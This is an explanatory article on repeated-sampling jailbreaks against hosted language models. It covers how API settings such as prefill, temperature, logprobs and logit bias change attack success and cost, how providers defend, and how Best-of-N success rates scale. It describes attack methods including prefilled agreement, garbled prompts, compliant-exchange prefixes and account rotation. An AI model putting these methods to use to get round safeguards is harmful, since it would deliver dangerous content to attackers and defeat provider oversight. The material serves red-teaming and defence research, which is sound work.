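# API settings and the cost of repeated-sampling attacks on language models

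## Repeated attempts and the settings an API exposes

In a repeated-sampling attack on a language model, the attacker sends the same forbidden request, or small variations of it, until the model complies. Each attempt is one request and the one answer it returns. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals, only to its application programming interface (API), through which a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic lets outside software send requests to its models and bills for the answers. An API also accepts settings that control how the words of an answer are picked, how many answers come back and what information accompanies them. Developers use these settings for ordinary purposes, such as making output more varied or easier to reproduce, but the settings also affect how many attempts an attack takes and how much each one costs.

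All this concerns models that a provider hosts. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and whoever runs it controls every setting.

### How a model draws an answer

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, describes the process as a loop. The model reads the text so far and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A program called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the loop repeats. A greedy decoder always picks the most likely token. A sampling decoder picks at random according to these probabilities, so a token with a probability of 20% is chosen about one time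 in five.

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, however low its score, because exponentials are always positive. Training a model to refuse lowers the scores of tokens that lead towards compliance, but does not remove those tokens from the vocabulary. Because the model chooses each token based on the text so far, one unlikely token near the start can lead it to comply in the rest of the answer.

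In a hypothetical example, a model opens its answer to a forbidden request with a refusal 99.8% of the time and with agreement 0.2% of the time. Half of the answers that open with agreement go on to give the harmful content, and the other half break off or turn vague. The model therefore gives a harmful answer in 0.2% × 50% = 0.1% of attempts. This is the per-attempt probability, p, the chance that a single attempt at a given request succeeds. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it the elicitation probability of a query. A safety test that draws one answer per request will nearly always miss a harmful answer this rare, which is why *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) warns that such tests may give a false sense of security.

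### The settings

Google Cloud's developer documentation page *Content generation parameters* shows a single request that sets several of these controls, with the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" The same prompt can illustrate all of the controls.

Temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities from which the decoder draws. The software divides every score z by the temperature T before applying softmax, so that token i receives the probability

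exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Hydari and Iqbal work this through for an imaginary customer-service system with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for clarification | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

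The scores are the same in every row. At a low temperature, a model asked why the sky is blue gives nearly the same explanation of scattered sunlight each time, while at a high temperature the wording varies and the answer sometimes goes off topic. A temperature of zero would require dividing by zero, so software that accepts the value usually switches to greedy or near-greedy decoding.

Top-k and top-p remove the least likely tokens before one is drawn. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (this p is not the per-attempt probability p). In the middle row of the table, a top-k of 2 leaves "look up order" and "escalate case", now at 75.9% and 24.1%. A top-p of 0.95 keeps three tokens, because the first two add up to only 83.9%, and "deny request" drops to zero. For the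 question about the sky, either setting removes the stray words that a high temperature would let in. *Decoding Decoded* (2024) traces temperature sampling to a 1985 paper and the two cut-offs to papers from 2018 and 2019. The 2019 paper, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, notes that a temperature below 1 also makes unlikely tokens less likely, but doesn't rule any out. Google's sample request combines a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20 with a temperature of 0, at which the two cut-offs have no effect.

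A seed is the starting number for the formula a computer uses to generate "random" numbers. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so two identical requests with the same seed and settings should return the same answer, word for word. However, Google Cloud's *GenerationConfig* reference page describes seeded output as only "mostly deterministic". One cause, Hydari and Iqbal explain, is that servers process many customers' requests together in batches. The make-up of a batch can shift the token scores very slightly, and when two tokens are almost tied, a slight shift can change which one is chosen and all the text after it. This can also happen with greedy decoding.

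The n-completions setting controls how many independent answers one request returns. With n set to 5, a request returns five answers, each of which counts as one attempt. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, the company charges for the tokens generated across all the answers.

Logprobs are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to tokens, which the API returns with the answer. If an answer begins with "The" and that token has a logprob of −0.22, the model gave it a probability of about 80%. The caller can also request the most likely alternatives at each position.

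Logit bias lets the caller send numbers that the software adds to the scores of chosen tokens before sampling the next token. On OpenAI's scale of −100 to 100, a value of −100 on the token for "light" in effect bans the word. Small values only make a token more or less likely. At a temperature of 1, adding 1 to a token's score multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

Prefill is text that the caller writes as the start of the model's answer, which the model then continues. If the caller asks the question about the sky and prefills "In one sentence, the sky is blue because", the model will normally complete the sentence and skip the preamble. Anthropic's *메시지 생성* (the Korean edition of its reference page on creating a message) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the Sun. The caller prefills "The best answer is (" and the model returns "B)", which a program can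 read directly.

A rate limit caps the number of requests or tokens an account can use in a given time. The provider sets the limit, and callers who exceed it get an error message. If the limit is 50 requests a minute, a caller who has already sent 50 in that minute has to wait before sending another.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that every attempt at a request succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened on the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

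1 − (1 − p)^N.

For the model with a p of 0.1%, 100 attempts give a 9.5% chance of at least one success. The chance reaches 50% at 693 attempts, since 0.999^693 is almost exactly one half. It rises to 63% at 1,000 attempts and 95% at 2,995. For small p, the number of attempts needed for a given chance of success is very nearly proportional to 1/p, so halving p roughly doubles the number of attempts.

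The chance of at least one success differs from the average number of successes, which is N × p. Angell and colleagues imagine a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. They correctly write that this produces an average of one harmful answer a day. In a footnote, they also use the average to approximate the chance of at least one harmful answer a day, but that chance is 63%, because some days bring two or three harmful answers and others bring none. The approximation is accurate only when N × p is well below one.

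The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and some settings remove that independence. If the attacker repeats an identical prompt with a fixed seed or greedy decoding, each answer is the same apart from small variations introduced by the server, so a thousand attempts are little more likely to succeed than one. Varying the prompt restores some variety, but each version then has its own p. The chance of at least one success, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk, is then one minus the product of the chances of failure, (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) and so on.

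The probability also differs between forbidden requests, which affects the success rates that researchers publish. The usual measure, the attack success rate (ASR), is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. ASR@N is the share for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own fixed probability, p, and treat the attempts on it as independent trials. The expected ASR@N is then the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over the requests. Putting the average p into the formula instead gives too high a figure when p varies and N is greater than 1. For example, if p is 0.2% for one request and zero for another, the average p is 0.1%, which would give an ASR@1000 of 63%. The correct expected value is 43%, because no number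 of attempts helps with the second request. Measured success rises with N at a rate that depends on how p is distributed across requests.

Cost follows from the same assumptions. Let E be the expected number of attempts up to and including the first success. The attacker always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and leaves the attacker where they started. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. If an attempt costs c, the expected cost of a success is

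c / p.

If each attempt costs one cent and has a 0.1% chance p of succeeding, a harmful answer costs ten dollars on average. The price c should include more than the provider's bill, because someone or something has to recognise the one harmful answer among a thousand refusals. Feng and colleagues therefore count a judge, the attacker and the target model as part of every attempt.

A cap on attempts doesn't change this ratio. An attacker who gives up after N failures makes (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p attempts on average and succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, so the average number of attempts per success is still 1/p. The cap lowers the chance of success and the total spent by the same proportion. It raises the cost per success only if getting around it adds a cost, such as that of opening a new account.

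### What each setting changes

A setting can change three quantities in the formulas: the probability p, the price c and the number of attempts N. It can also change how much an attacker learns from a failed attempt. Neither formula includes this information, but an attacker can use it to choose a next prompt with a higher p.

| What changes | Settings | Consequence for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
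| Per-attempt probability (p) | Temperature, top-p, top-k, logit bias, prefill | More or fewer attempts needed, and cost per success moves with them |
| Information in each answer | Logprobs, seed | Better or worse choice of the next prompt |
| Price of an attempt (c) | n-completions | Same number of attempts, different bill |
| Number of attempts allowed (N) | Rate limit | Lower chance of success in a given time |

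Prefill has the most direct effect on p. In the invented example, the model opens with agreement in 0.2% of draws, and half of those answers are harmful. A caller who writes the opening can make every answer start with agreement. If half of the answers are still harmful, p rises from 0.1% to 50% and the expected number of attempts falls from a thousand to two. That fraction depends on the model, since training can teach a model to refuse even after it has begun to agree.

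The effect of temperature is less predictable. If the opening is a choice between two tokens, refusal at 99.8% and agreement at 0.2%, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 raises agreement to 4.3%. With nothing else changed, p would rise to about 2%. But the rest of the vocabulary also gains probability, and every later token becomes noisier, so more of the answers that begin with agreement end in nonsense. A higher temperature can even lower p for a request that the model would usually answer.

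Unlike temperature, the top-p and top-k cut-offs can reduce a token's probability to exactly zero. With top-p set to 0.95, the refusal token, at 99.8%, meets the threshold alone, so the decoder cannot draw the agreement token at that position. The attack can then succeed only if the model shifts from refusing to complying later in the answer. A caller who can loosen top-p and top-k may therefore make responses possible that tighter defaults had ruled out.

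A few settings could go in more than one row. Requesting several completions per call may lower the price of each attempt because the caller sends the prompt only once. It also allows more attempts under a rate limit that counts requests rather than tokens. Logit bias raises p directly, but it can also provide information when the API returns logprobs. A caller can boost an unlikely token into the list of top tokens, read its probability and correct for the known bias. The seed is listed under information because it helps an attacker compare prompts. If the random draws are fixed, a difference between two answers comes from the difference between the prompts, to the extent that the server reproduces its own results.

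### Resampling and adaptive attacks

How much a setting matters depends on what the attacker does after a failed attempt. In a resampling attack, the attacker sends the same prompt again, or a random variation of it, and checks only whether the attack has worked, without using earlier answers to choose the next prompt. In an adaptive attack, the attacker chooses each prompt based on earlier answers. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) work with examples of both. Best-of-N, which tries randomly altered versions of a request, is a resampling attack. PAIR and TAP are adaptive attacks that use a language model to refine their prompts over successive rounds.

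The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N applies to resampling, where p stays fixed. In an adaptive attack, p changes between attempts and rises if the refinements work. Suppose p starts at 0.1% and the attacker learns enough from each failure to multiply it by 1.01. The attacker then needs 208 attempts for an even chance of success, compared with 693 for resampling.

Logprobs can replace a great deal of sampling for an adaptive attacker, though a pure resampler never uses them. Suppose two prompts succeed on 0.1% and 0.2% of attempts. Both almost always return refusals, so an attacker counting successes would need about 12,000 attempts on each prompt before the expected difference reached two standard errors. If the difference lies in the first token and the API returns that token among its top alternatives, one request per prompt reveals it. This measurement is only a proxy, because, as Jones and colleagues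 point out, the probability of one specific output may not reflect how likely a model is to produce useful instructions.

An attacker who repeats one fixed prompt depends entirely on randomness in the model's answers, and greedy decoding removes almost all of it. An adaptive attacker, who changes the prompt between attempts, can make progress without randomness. Greedy decoding may even make this easier, because differences between answers are then easier to interpret.

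Rate limits and the setting for several completions per call (n) also affect resampling and adaptive attacks differently. A resampler can send a thousand attempts at once, from one account or many, because no attempt depends on another's result. An adaptive attacker has to read one answer, or one batch of answers, before writing the next prompt. Several completions per call therefore suit resampling well and help an adaptive attacker mainly by showing more accurately how a single prompt performs. A limit on requests per minute slows resampling most, while an adaptive attack that needs few attempts may never reach it.

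## Four views on where the defence belongs

An attacker's expected cost per harmful answer is c / p. To raise it, a provider can restrict the settings that increase p or guide the attacker, train the model so that p stays tiny at any setting, or detect and cut off accounts that keep sending forbidden requests. A fourth option is to leave the settings alone, on the grounds that restricting them would hurt customers more than attackers. Each position has defenders, but few of them had repeated sampling in mind. Much of the argument comes from two related problems: model stealing, in which someone uses API answers to work out a model's parameters, and distillation, in which someone trains another model on the answers.

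### Limit what the interface reveals and accepts

A provider can change its API without retraining the model, and the change applies to every caller at once. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, make the most general argument for placing the defence there. They treat each answer as a signal about whether an attack will work. An answer that comes with logprobs or the model's visible reasoning carries more information than the bare text, and they derive a minimum number of attempts that falls as the information per answer rises. They say providers now make ad hoc choices about what to hide. With such a formula, a provider could decide how much to disclose and how many requests to allow, and these settings would become "measurable safety margins". They present the problem as a balance between transparency and security. Their argument applies mainly to adaptive attacks.

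Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, came to the interface from a practical case. They combined logprobs with logit bias to recover one layer of models that OpenAI was selling through its API. They then listed changes that would stop the theft or make it dearer, and were frank that each has a price:

| Change to the API | What it would cost |
|---|---|
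| Remove logit bias | Customers lose a tool for constraining output or imitating fine-tuning |
| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Customers can still ban a word but can no longer favour one |
| Refuse requests that combine logit bias with logprobs | Customers lose only the uses that need both |
| Add noise to the scores | The model may become less useful |
| Limit logit-bias requests for any one prompt | The provider has to keep records of all users' requests, which creates privacy risks |

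Carlini and colleagues conclude that "small design decisions influence the overall security of a system". Both API parameters had looked harmless, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after hearing of the attack. Carlini and colleagues doubt that providers can hide the scores forever, because customers want them and because unrestricted control of temperature and top-k might also reveal them. Their proposals were meant to keep the model's weights secret. A jailbreaker wants a harmful answer instead, so the proposals apply to jailbreaking only where the attacker uses the same information.

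Anthropic has restricted a different part of its interface for a similar reason. Its API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the customer sends back with the next turn of the conversation. According to Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking*, a caller who edited the earlier conversation could get the model to decrypt and print that reasoning, which is useful for distillation. For the accounts and models covered by the change, the API now rejects such edited requests unless the developer agrees to drop the reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that editing has legitimate uses and offers other ways to do most of the same things.

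It is hard to find anyone who makes this case for two settings that matter a good deal to repeated sampling. One is temperature. The closest example is *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of jailbreaks on models that can call outside functions. It includes a temperature of 0 among the defences it tests, on the reasoning that more deterministic output will stray less from the model's "default safety-oriented behavior". This was an experimental condition, and no provider seems to have publicly proposed capping temperature for this purpose.

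The other is prefill, which Anthropic stopped accepting at the end of a conversation with its Claude 4.6 models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says newer models follow instructions well enough that most users can manage without it. Given how far prefill can raise p, it is easy to think of a security reason for the change, but the page doesn't give one, and it would be wrong to attribute one to Anthropic.

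### Make the model safe at any setting

API restrictions do not protect an open-weight model, and whoever runs one can also switch off any filter around it. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) conclude that developers of such models have to rely mainly on safeguards inside the model, and they call for stronger ones. They say prefill works because safety training often makes refusal likely immediately after a harmful request, and prefill skips that point. They report that some recent models resist prefill better than earlier ones, though none they examined resists it fully.

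The argument also has some force for hosted models. Closing one setting doesn't change the model itself, and an attacker may get the same behaviour another way. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent unaltered harmful requests to a small open-weight model many times at their software's default temperature. They obtained harmful answers to some requests that the model had refused when asked once. They suggest, as a hypothesis, that alignment may amount to "probabilistic suppression rather than robust behavioral exclusion", and that a safety guarantee should therefore cover the cumulative chance of failure over many attempts. However, some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that an automatic judge had accepted, and results from a small, old model are weak evidence about the systems that companies now sell.

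Strict exclusion is impossible because softmax gives every token some probability. A more workable standard would be a p so low that 1/p attempts cost more than the answer is worth, at every setting the caller can choose. Even that standard is demanding. In a statement about access to its Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models, Anthropic wrote that it suspects "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider". Its testers had not found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of capabilities, but it considers every safeguard in the industry vulnerable to narrower ones. A narrower jailbreak is enough for an attacker who wants one particular answer.

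### Act on accounts and volume

Repeated sampling leaves a record of failed attempts, which is long when p is small. A single refused request may come from curiosity or poor wording, but a thousand versions of the same request from one account are much harder to explain, unless the account belongs to a safety tester.

Providers make this argument themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a prompt that "may seem benign on its own" but whose purpose becomes clear when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts. For misuse more generally, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes investigating "patterns of violations" and acting against accounts. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk and sends an error and a warning email to any organisation that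 repeatedly reaches a high threshold. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model.

Many of OpenAI's customers are businesses whose own users write the prompts, so OpenAI lets a business attach a safety identifier, a stable label for each user, to its requests. OpenAI can then block a single identifier. If suspicious cyber activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may limit either one identifier or the whole organisation.

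*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) gives the argument some support. It describes a monitor that keeps a record across sessions to catch AI agents that split an attack among many of them. The monitor's designers were surprised that it also helped catch repeated jailbreak attempts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but not as activity built up within one conversation. This suits repeated sampling, because each attempt is normally a new conversation.

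An attacker can respond by opening another account, and Anthropic reports that the networks behind distillation replace each banned account with a new one. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) acknowledges that a determined attacker could rotate between accounts, but argues that the rotation itself may look abnormal to the provider. It also suggests that providers make disposable identities harder to obtain, for instance by checking identity or payment details more strictly. On this view, the provider doesn't have to catch every attacker if each new account adds enough to the cost of continuing.

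### Keep the features open

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered nearly the same technique as Carlini and colleagues at about the same time, but drew almost the opposite conclusion. They write that the supposed vulnerability may be "more of a feature than a bug". The probabilities a model produces follow a mathematical pattern peculiar to that model, and a customer with logprobs and logit bias can recover this pattern and use it as a signature to check whether the provider has changed the model without announcing it. An auditor could discover that a company is selling access to a stolen model, or to one whose licence forbids commercial use. Without a method like this, outsiders have to take the provider's word.

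Finlayson and colleagues also think the harm is small, because knowing the width of a model's internal layers does not let a competitor copy the model, and the hidden instructions that a similar method can expose should never have contained secrets. They concede that removing logit bias would block their method, but they presume that many clients find the setting useful, and they see no need to change accepted practice in API design. They weigh harms to providers but not the harm that someone may do to other people by using logprobs to improve a jailbreak.

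Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefill to developers for skipping preambles, enforcing data formats such as JSON and keeping a character consistent in role-play. The later page announcing prefill's withdrawal adds other uses, including resuming an interrupted answer and getting past unnecessary refusals. A developer who uses prefill to get past a refusal does exactly what an attacker does, only with a different request, so an API cannot easily allow one and block the other.

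### Combining the views

A hosted model can have several of these defences at once. Struppek and colleagues note that companies with closed models can add input and output filters that work alongside whatever the model has learned. Better training also helps with account enforcement, because if training divides p by ten, the attacker leaves about ten times as many failures for a monitor to find. But where a setting makes the attack succeed almost at once, monitoring for volume is of little use because no pattern has time to form.

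Interface limits are also used alongside account checks. Anthropic introduced its restriction on edited conversations for new accounts, where it saw the most distillation-related abuse, but on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the restriction applies to everyone. The API can also leave out reasoning produced by an account that is no longer in good standing, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* page for developers.

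Account checks can also help keep API features available. According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, safety identifiers reduce the chance that one user's misuse disrupts access for the rest of an organisation. A provider could similarly keep logprobs available to customers it has vetted and withhold them from new accounts. This kind of enforcement reduces privacy because it depends on keeping records of what people asked. For customers whose data it has agreed not to retain, OpenAI adds checks on individual requests.

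The real conflict is over whether to close a setting or keep it open for the same customer, and compromise doesn't always resolve it. Refusing requests that combine logit bias with logprobs is one of the more attractive options in the table because it would inconvenience few ordinary developers. But the practical form of the auditing method that Finlayson and colleagues describe uses that combination, and the audit becomes far more expensive without it.

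### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much an auditor's access is worth when it also helps an attacker, but much of it depends on facts that researchers can measure.

- Does randomness matter? If most harmful answers come from unlucky draws, a low temperature would prevent them, and the reasoning in *Beyond the Prompt* would support a cap. If attackers can get the same variety by rewording the prompt, a cap would achieve little.
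- How much do logprobs save an attacker? Kaneko and Baldwin's argument for limiting them needs the saving to be large, and needs real attackers to be adaptive. With a small saving, the benefits to auditors would be easier to defend.
- Does removing prefill remove the weakness, or only one way of reaching it? An ordinary prompt that persuades the model to begin its answer with agreement might do the same work. In that case training matters more than the API.
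- Do limits hold? That depends on what a new account costs the attacker in money or time. Where accounts are cheap and plentiful, the provider has to rely on a low p.
- What do legitimate users lose? Anthropic believes that structured outputs and plain instructions can replace most uses of prefill, while Finlayson and colleagues expect clients to miss logit bias. The answer may differ between a developer who needs tidy output and an auditor who needs the probabilities themselves.

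## How success grows with the number of attempts

How quickly ASR@N rises on a real set of requests depends on how p is spread across them, which researchers have had to measure.

### Best-of-N Jailbreaking

The best-known measurements come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and sent each one to a model up to 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. For each attempt, a program garbled the text in a new way by shuffling letters inside words, changing capitals at random and replacing a few characters, but kept the request readable. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the attack on a request stopped at the first success. The researchers then read every answer GPT-4o had flagged and counted it as a success if it contained relevant harmful information, even if incomplete.

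A single attempt with the unaltered text had succeeded on 0.6% of the requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is one request out of 159, and on none for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Garbled text and repetition changed the picture:

| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 | Cost at 100 | Cost at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | $3 | $321 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | $13 | $1,311 |
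| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | $9 | $866 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | $14 | $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | $22 | $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | $34 | $3,428 |

These figures are for models from 2024 and are now out of date. For the two Gemini models, Hughes and colleagues switched off an optional safety filter in the API, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. The attack also succeeded 52% of the time on a version of Llama 3 8B protected by circuit breaking, an open-source defence, and it worked with requests drawn as images or spoken aloud. Hughes and colleagues reported similar success against o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, when they presented the work at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

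The costs include the GPT-4o grader, which made up 95% of the bill for the cheapest models. The figures for small numbers of attempts are probably too low. The attack drops each request once it succeeds, so the first hundred rounds should be the most expensive, yet the reported cost of 100 attempts is exactly a hundredth of the cost of 10,000. Hughes and colleagues seem to have spread the cost of the full run evenly over its rounds.

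#### Garbling compared with plain resampling

To check whether repetition alone might explain part of the attack's success, Hughes and colleagues sent each unaltered request 500 times at a temperature of 1. Depending on the model, garbled prompts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as resending the unaltered ones. After 500 attempts, garbled prompts had succeeded on 23% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, 57% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66% to GPT-4o, according to the cost table (the paper's running text seems to swap the figures for the last two models).

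A second experiment, in which the researchers sent garbled prompts that had worked another 100 times each, helps to explain the gap. The repeats produced a harmful answer 15% of the time for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the other models in between. If every garbled version of a request had the same p, a version that had worked once would do no better on repeats than any other. But half of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had still failed after 250 attempts, which would be very unlikely if p were typically near 46%. Most garbled versions of a hard request must therefore have almost no chance of working, while a few have a good one. The attack's success depends partly on finding one of those few versions and partly on chance each time the model samples an answer.

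This also explains why garbling makes the attack less dependent on temperature. At a temperature of 0, 500 attempts with plain resampling barely raised the ASR, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The garbled attack still worked at that temperature, though its ASR fell by amounts ranging from 0.7% for Claude 3 Opus to 27.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

#### Adding a prefix

Hughes and colleagues also combined garbling with a prefix, a block of text placed before the request in the attacker's prompt (unlike prefill, which is the start of the model's answer). For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the prefix was a hundred invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests.

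| Model | ASR@6,000, garbling alone | ASR@6,000, with prefix | Attempts with prefix to match garbling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 97% | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 89% | 218 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58% | 94% | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 57% | 353 |

The prefix for Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on only 6.3% of requests when used alone, so a one-off test would have made it look like a weak attack. Combined with repeated sampling, it cut the number of attempts needed by a factor of 28, about what would happen if it multiplied every small per-attempt success probability by 28. It cut the cost by less than that, because its hundred sample exchanges make every prompt much longer.

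### Fifty requests, a hundred answers each

Plain resampling did worse in the comparison, but it can still succeed against a model that looks safe on one attempt. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model released in 2023, by drawing 100 answers to each of 50 unaltered requests at a temperature of 0.8. None of their three automatic judges found a success with one answer per request. From their own reading, the researchers estimated that about 42% of the requests succeeded at least once in 100 answers.

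That estimate is informal, since they had no written criteria for what counted as harmful. The automatic judges gave much higher figures, and they disagreed with one another:

| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Larger language model with scoring instructions | 50% |
| Informal human reading | about 42% |

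The more attempts a test allows, the more likely the judge is to count a harmless answer as a success. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a hundred, the chance of at least one false success on a request the model never answered is 1% for a single attempt and 63% for 100 attempts. A rise in measured success may therefore come partly from the judge's mistakes. Hughes and colleagues checked the flagged answers by hand, which makes their figures more trustworthy than those of studies that rely on automatic grading alone.

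### Why the average follows a power law

When Hughes and colleagues plotted their results, they found that most models followed a simple curve,

−log(ASR@N) ≈ C × N^(−k),

where C and k are constants for each model. This is a power law. When the ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is nearly equal to the share of requests still unbroken, so the curve describes how slowly the last failures disappear. From the table of their results, k works out at about 0.28 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.38 for GPT-4o. Halving the left-hand side therefore takes about twelve times as many attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about six times as many on GPT-4o.

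The power law is puzzling because, if each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the Best-of-N data and confirmed that success on each individual request followed the exponential formula. The power law appeared only when they averaged over the requests.

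The hardest requests explain this. After N attempts, the attacker has almost certainly broken the requests whose p is well above 1/N and has probably not broken those whose p is well below it. The share of requests still unbroken is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/N. Each tenfold increase in attempts lowers this boundary by a factor of ten, but if many requests have very small p, a good number of them will still be below it.

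#### A worked example

The beta distribution is a standard way of describing how a probability varies within a group. It has two parameters, here a and b. Near zero, the share of requests with p below some small value x is proportional to x^a. Putting 1/N in place of x gives a share proportional to N^(−a), so the remaining failures shrink as a power of N. The exact average is

Γ(a + b) Γ(b + N) / (Γ(b) Γ(a + b + N)),

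where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions. For large N this is close to a constant times N^(−a).

With a = 0.5 and b = 49.5, the average p is 1%. The table compares this group with one in which every request has a p of exactly 1%.

| Attempts per request | Unbroken if every p is 1% | Unbroken if p follows the beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% |
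| 1,000 | 0.004% | 22% |
| 4,000 | practically none | 11% |
| 16,000 | practically none | 5.5% |

A single attempt cannot distinguish the two groups. After 1,000 attempts, the attack has succeeded on almost all of the first group but still fails on more than a fifth of the second. From then on, halving the remaining failures takes four times as many attempts. The general factor is 2^(1/a), which would be 16 at a = 0.25.

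The same table shows what a defender gains by making every request harder to break. If training or removing a setting divides every p by ten, 10,000 attempts achieve roughly what 1,000 did before. In this example, the share of requests still unbroken after 10,000 attempts rises from 7% to about 22%, but the attacker still succeeds on most of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent k appears if and only if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(k−1), so a beta distribution isn't required. They also explained why Llama 3 8B's ASR rose faster than any power law in the Best-of-N data. The model had no group of very hard requests, since the attack succeeded on every request within the 10,000 attempts.

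A request's difficulty seems to depend largely on the request itself and less on the model. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts each one took and compared the rankings between models. The correlations were typically between 0.6 and 0.8, though the number of attempts for a given request could differ greatly between models. For the model with circuit breaking, the correlations were only 0.3 to 0.5. That defence may therefore have protected against a different set of requests.

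### Predicting large budgets from small ones

Few testers can afford 10,000 attempts at every request, so the practical use of these curves is to predict the results of many attempts from fewer. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the text ASR at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were too low for the models that were easiest to break, partly because the calculation set p to zero for any request on which no attempt had yet succeeded.

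SABER, which Feng and colleagues published in January 2026, avoids that assumption and needs fewer attempts. It has three steps:

1. Make n attempts at every request, for example 100, and count the successes on each.
2. Find the beta distribution that makes those counts most likely. This treats a count of zero as evidence that p is small, without concluding that it is zero.
3. Start from the measured ASR@n and extend the curve with the fitted value of a.

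The formula for the last step is

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^a.

If an attack has broken 60% of requests after 100 attempts and the fitted a is 0.5, the predicted success rate after 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × √0.1, or about 87%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B with three attacks and two automatic judges, for twelve combinations in total. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the detailed results average to 1.66.) The comparison method, which put each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N, was off by 12.04 points. It is a weak baseline because it assumes that a request with no observed successes will never succeed. SABER's largest error was about six points, for garbled text against GPT-4.1 mini, where it predicted 82.5% and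 the true rate was 88.6%. The simple method predicted 67% in that case.

The method can also estimate how many attempts are needed to reach a target ASR. For garbled text against Llama 3.1 8B, it predicted that 95% success would take 466 attempts, and the actual number was 484. This was an easier test, since the prediction started from 200 attempts. Feng and colleagues' formula implies that failures disappear faster when a is larger, which contradicts their comment that a small a means risk grows quickly.

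#### Doubts about the beta distribution

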